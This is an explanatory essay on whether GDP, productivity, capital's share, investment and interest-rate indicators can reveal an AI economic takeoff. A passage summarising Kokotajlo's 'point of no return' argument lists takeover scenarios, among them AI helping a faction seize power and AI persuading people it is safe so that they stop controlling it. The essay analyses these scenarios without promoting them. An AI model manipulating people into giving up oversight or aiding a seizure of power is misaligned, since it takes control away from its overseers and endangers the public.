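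Two of the lab's additions follow the money people spend on a product through its entire supply chain. Suppose a laptop costs $1,000. The manufacturer pays its workers $200, keeps $300 for its owners and spends $500 on parts. If half of the money spent on parts eventually goes to owners of capital, capital's share of the price is 55%. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and everything that goes into it, without human labour.

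| Indicator | Evidence in June 2026 | What the lab saw |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth in total factor productivity | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Growth in labour productivity | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | High, but not decisively unusual |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continued its upward trend |
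| Capital's share along the supply chain for electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly down |
| The highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Computing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Continued its upward trend |
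| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

As of May, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) listed seven indicators as neutral, three as showing mild evidence of takeoff and two as showing strong evidence. The lab found no decisive evidence then or in its 1 July update, by which time it had renamed the page the Transformation Tracker.

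### How the tracker decides what is unusual

The ratings compare each indicator's recent values with what might have happened without a takeoff. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The lab fits a straight line to the indicator from the start of the data, usually 1997, to 2019. It also estimates how long departures from the line tend to last, since a bad year often follows another bad year.
2. It uses this model to simulate an alternative history up to 2019, then fits the model again to the simulated data. Repeating this many times allows for the chance that the original line was slightly wrong.
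3. From each new fit, it simulates values after 2019. The simulated values vary around the line's level in 2010, as if the trend had stopped there.
4. It averages the real values over a year and compares the result with the same average from the simulations.

If the real average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated averages, the indicator counts as strong evidence for a takeoff. From the 80th percentile up to the 95th, it counts as mild evidence. Between the 20th and the 80th, it is neutral, and at or below the 20th, it counts as evidence against a takeoff.

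For indicators that are shares, the lab first converts each share s to ln(s/(1−s)), because a share can't exceed 100%. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as one from 90% to 93%.

### False alarms

If the twelve indicators were independent and had no trend, and nothing unusual was happening, each would still have a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile. On average, chance alone would make 2.4 of them show evidence of takeoff, including 0.6 with strong evidence.

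In June, five indicators pointed toward a takeoff. Five or more would do so by chance about 7% of the time, so the result looks slightly suspicious. On average, 2.4 indicators would also point against a takeoff by chance, but none did.

But the indicators are correlated. A good year for output usually raises productivity too, and electricity makes up part of energy consumption. This doesn't change the average of 2.4 false alarms, but it makes very high and very low counts more common. If all twelve always moved together, the tracker would show twelve false alarms a fifth of the time and none otherwise. The chance of five or more false alarms is therefore higher than 7%.

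Long-running trends are a bigger problem, because the comparison assumes they stay flat after 2010. If capital's share kept rising by 0.47 points a year, as Nordhaus's estimate implies, it would be about 7.5 points above its 2010 level by 2026. If ordinary fluctuations take it more than 3 points above that level only 5% of the time (an invented figure), that trend alone would have carried the share past the 3-point threshold around 2016, six years before ChatGPT.

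Software and research assets have also long been growing in importance. In Nordhaus's 2015 data, they rose from 1.5% of private fixed assets in 1960 to 3.5% in 1990 and 5.2% in 2012. The lab itself describes both of its strong indicators as continuing historical upward trends. Continued trends are weak evidence of anything new, and AI needn't have contributed to either one.

The lab chose the flat comparison so that a persistent rise would count as evidence. If it extended the old trend instead, capital's share could rise steadily to 100% without looking unusual, even though machines would then be doing all the work. But judging whether AI has changed anything requires a comparison with the old trend. Publishing both comparisons would show whether an indicator has risen and whether it is above that trend.

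Apart from the two strong indicators, three of the remaining ten show mild evidence. Chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time, even if the indicators were independent. The three also measure computers, software and electricity, which companies need to build and run AI, so they are better evidence that companies are investing in AI than that AI is producing much.

### Quality changes and free services

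Growth figures could also stay ordinary because official statistics leave out some of AI's benefits. To estimate real output, statisticians adjust spending for price changes. If an app becomes twice as useful at the same price and they don't notice the improvement, measured output stays the same. A free chatbot adds nothing to consumption in GDP, however much people value it.

Much of this value still reaches GDP through businesses. If a free AI tool helps an airline carry more passengers with the same staff and aircraft, the airline's output and productivity rise. Nordhaus found that in 2002 businesses bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States.

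He thought the missing consumer benefits were too small to hide a singularity. Consumers spent about 2.5% of GDP on information technology, and he assumed the statistics understated productivity growth there by at most 10 percentage points a year. He calculated that this lowered measured productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points a year. He also estimated the value of people's free time online, and calculated that omitting it lowered measured growth by another 0.04 points.

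His own inputs seem to give larger figures, about 0.25 and 0.11 points. Those amounts would matter to a debate about why productivity grew slowly, but they are far too small to hide growth of 20% a year.

The same is probably true of generative AI so far. Its estimated consumer surplus in the United States is $172 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of GDP. If all of that appeared in the three years after ChatGPT's release, annual growth was about 0.2 percentage points higher than measured.

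Statistics have always left out benefits like these. Nordhaus cites the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that the unmeasured value of older inventions, such as electricity and antibiotics, was far greater than that of information technology. The missing benefits could hide an acceleration only if they were growing much faster than they used to.

### The productivity J-curve

Before a firm gains much from a new technology, it has to reorganise its work and train its staff. Official statistics mostly count this effort as a cost, although it is an investment. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

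Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. This year, five of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around AI. Output falls to 95, so productivity seems to drop 5%. Next year, all 100 return to production and make 110 units. Productivity seems to jump 16%, although the redesign raised it by only 10%.

The J-curve could hide a takeoff at first and exaggerate it later. It also makes it hard to disprove the claim that AI is already helping, because weak productivity could mean either that firms are still investing or that AI isn't useful. Directly measuring how much time firms spend on training and reorganisation would help. If they spent substantial time on it and output per worker still hadn't improved several years later, the J-curve would no longer be a good explanation for weak productivity.

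### Data centres raise output before AI does any work

GDP counts a new data centre as investment while companies are building it. If a company spends $10 billion on one, including $4 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by $6 billion even if the company never uses it.

Spending on data centres can raise growth only while it keeps rising. If annual spending rises from 1% of GDP to 2%, and half of the increase goes on imports, it adds about half a percentage point to growth that year. If spending then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing to growth the next year, and if spending falls, it reduces growth.

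Total factor productivity is a better guide here than GDP. Statisticians count a finished data centre as additional capital, so it doesn't by itself raise total factor productivity.

The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise in data-centre investment and higher prices for inputs such as memory chips. It also finds that most firms use AI little or not at all. Spending on AI could therefore affect growth figures well before the use of AI does.

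### Whether AI explains faster productivity growth

US labour productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade, according to Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs a lab at Stanford. In February 2026, he said the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*).

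The Decoder objects that the growth may have come from building AI infrastructure, and that a correlation can't show that AI caused it. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. He acknowledges that productivity data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters.

Other economists disagree about how much AI has contributed:

- Alex Imas had thought AI's gains weren't yet visible in national data. After a large upward revision in March 2026, he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he could see signs of them.
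- Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, think AI's effect is still small. They say the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.
- The Penn Wharton Budget Model puts AI's contribution to total factor productivity at 0.01 percentage points, according to Quartz.

The Penn Wharton figure of 0.01 points isn't directly comparable with 2.7%, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment. But it is far smaller than the 1.3-point rise in labour productivity. To explain the whole rise, AI would have had to make, say, a tenth of all work 13% more productive within a year. That is possible, but hard to reconcile with how little most firms use AI.

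Data revisions add to the uncertainty. Brynjolfsson's argument relied partly on a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs, roughly a quarter of a percent of US employment. With output unchanged, that revision alone would raise output per worker by about the same percentage. The evidence for an AI effect on national productivity is therefore weak so far, but it would strengthen if productivity kept growing at 2.7% while data-centre investment levelled off.

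Messer (2026) argues in an October commentary, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, that the gains will appear only when companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it. Cost-cutting can still raise productivity, because a firm that makes the same amount with fewer workers produces more per worker. National output rises only if the displaced workers find other productive work, or if customers spend the money they save on something that other people produce.

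### Decisive events could come before growth

Even perfect GDP figures might arrive too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks the most important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. The abilities AI needs to bring about that point may differ from those it needs to speed up the economy, and their effects may take different amounts of time to appear. He therefore thinks anyone who expects the point of no return to coincide with faster economic growth has to explain why.

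He gives several ways the point of no return could come first:

- An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be worth the money to a political faction, but far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.
- Seizing political or military power might take less time than designing new products, building factories and putting robots to work.
- Rival governments might keep their best AI secret, so the rest of the economy couldn't use it.
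- AI might persuade people that it is safe, and they might stop trying to control it.

Kokotajlo also uses European colonialism to show that a large shift in power can come before an economic acceleration. By 1700, European empires ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, but world output was still close to its old trend. Growth became much faster only in the nineteenth century. The conquest took two centuries, however, so it is weak evidence about how quickly AI would act.

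He claims only that decisive events could come before faster growth. They could also come at the same time or years later. The argument shows that ordinary GDP growth is no reason to feel safe, but it doesn't establish how likely any of these events is.

GDP remains the right test for predictions that AI will speed up the whole economy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. Over thousands of years, higher output supported more people, who then produced more goods and ideas. If AI could replace workers, higher output could similarly pay for more AI. A prediction of explosive growth by a particular date is wrong if world output is still growing by 3% a year on that date. GDP can also test Christiano's prediction that world output will double over a four-year period before it doubles within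 a single year.

GDP is more useful for confirming a takeoff than for ruling one out. If a rich country grew 10% a year when it wasn't recovering from a recession, that would be strong evidence that something extraordinary was happening. Growth of 2% is compatible with a slow wave in software, a secret project close to success, or AI that simply isn't very useful yet.

### Interest rates as a forecast

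Interest rates could provide an earlier warning, because they depend partly on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders would then demand higher rates. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + γg

where ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is expected growth in their consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2% a year, the rate is 3%.

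If people become certain that growth will stay at 2% for eight years and then rise to 30% for two, they expect growth to average 7.6% over the decade. The ten-year interest rate therefore rises to about 8.6% immediately, eight years before growth does. An expected catastrophe could also raise rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab measures real rates with US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. It expects rates to rise if AI makes capital more productive, since firms would then pay more to borrow. In June it rated the ten-year real rate high but neutral. This is decent evidence that investors as a whole don't confidently expect explosive growth within ten years, but only weak evidence that they are right. Investors may not have thought carefully about a takeoff, or may doubt that they could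 profit from betting on one.

Expectations of a takeoff might not raise interest rates much either. People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, and extra saving pushes rates down. If most of the gains went to a few owners, many people could expect the economy to boom without expecting to become richer themselves.

Interest rates can also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing or borrowing to build data centres. Comparing bonds of different maturities could help distinguish these causes. If investors expected growth to explode in eight years, ten-year rates should rise well above five-year rates, whereas borrowing for a data-centre boom this year would probably raise both.
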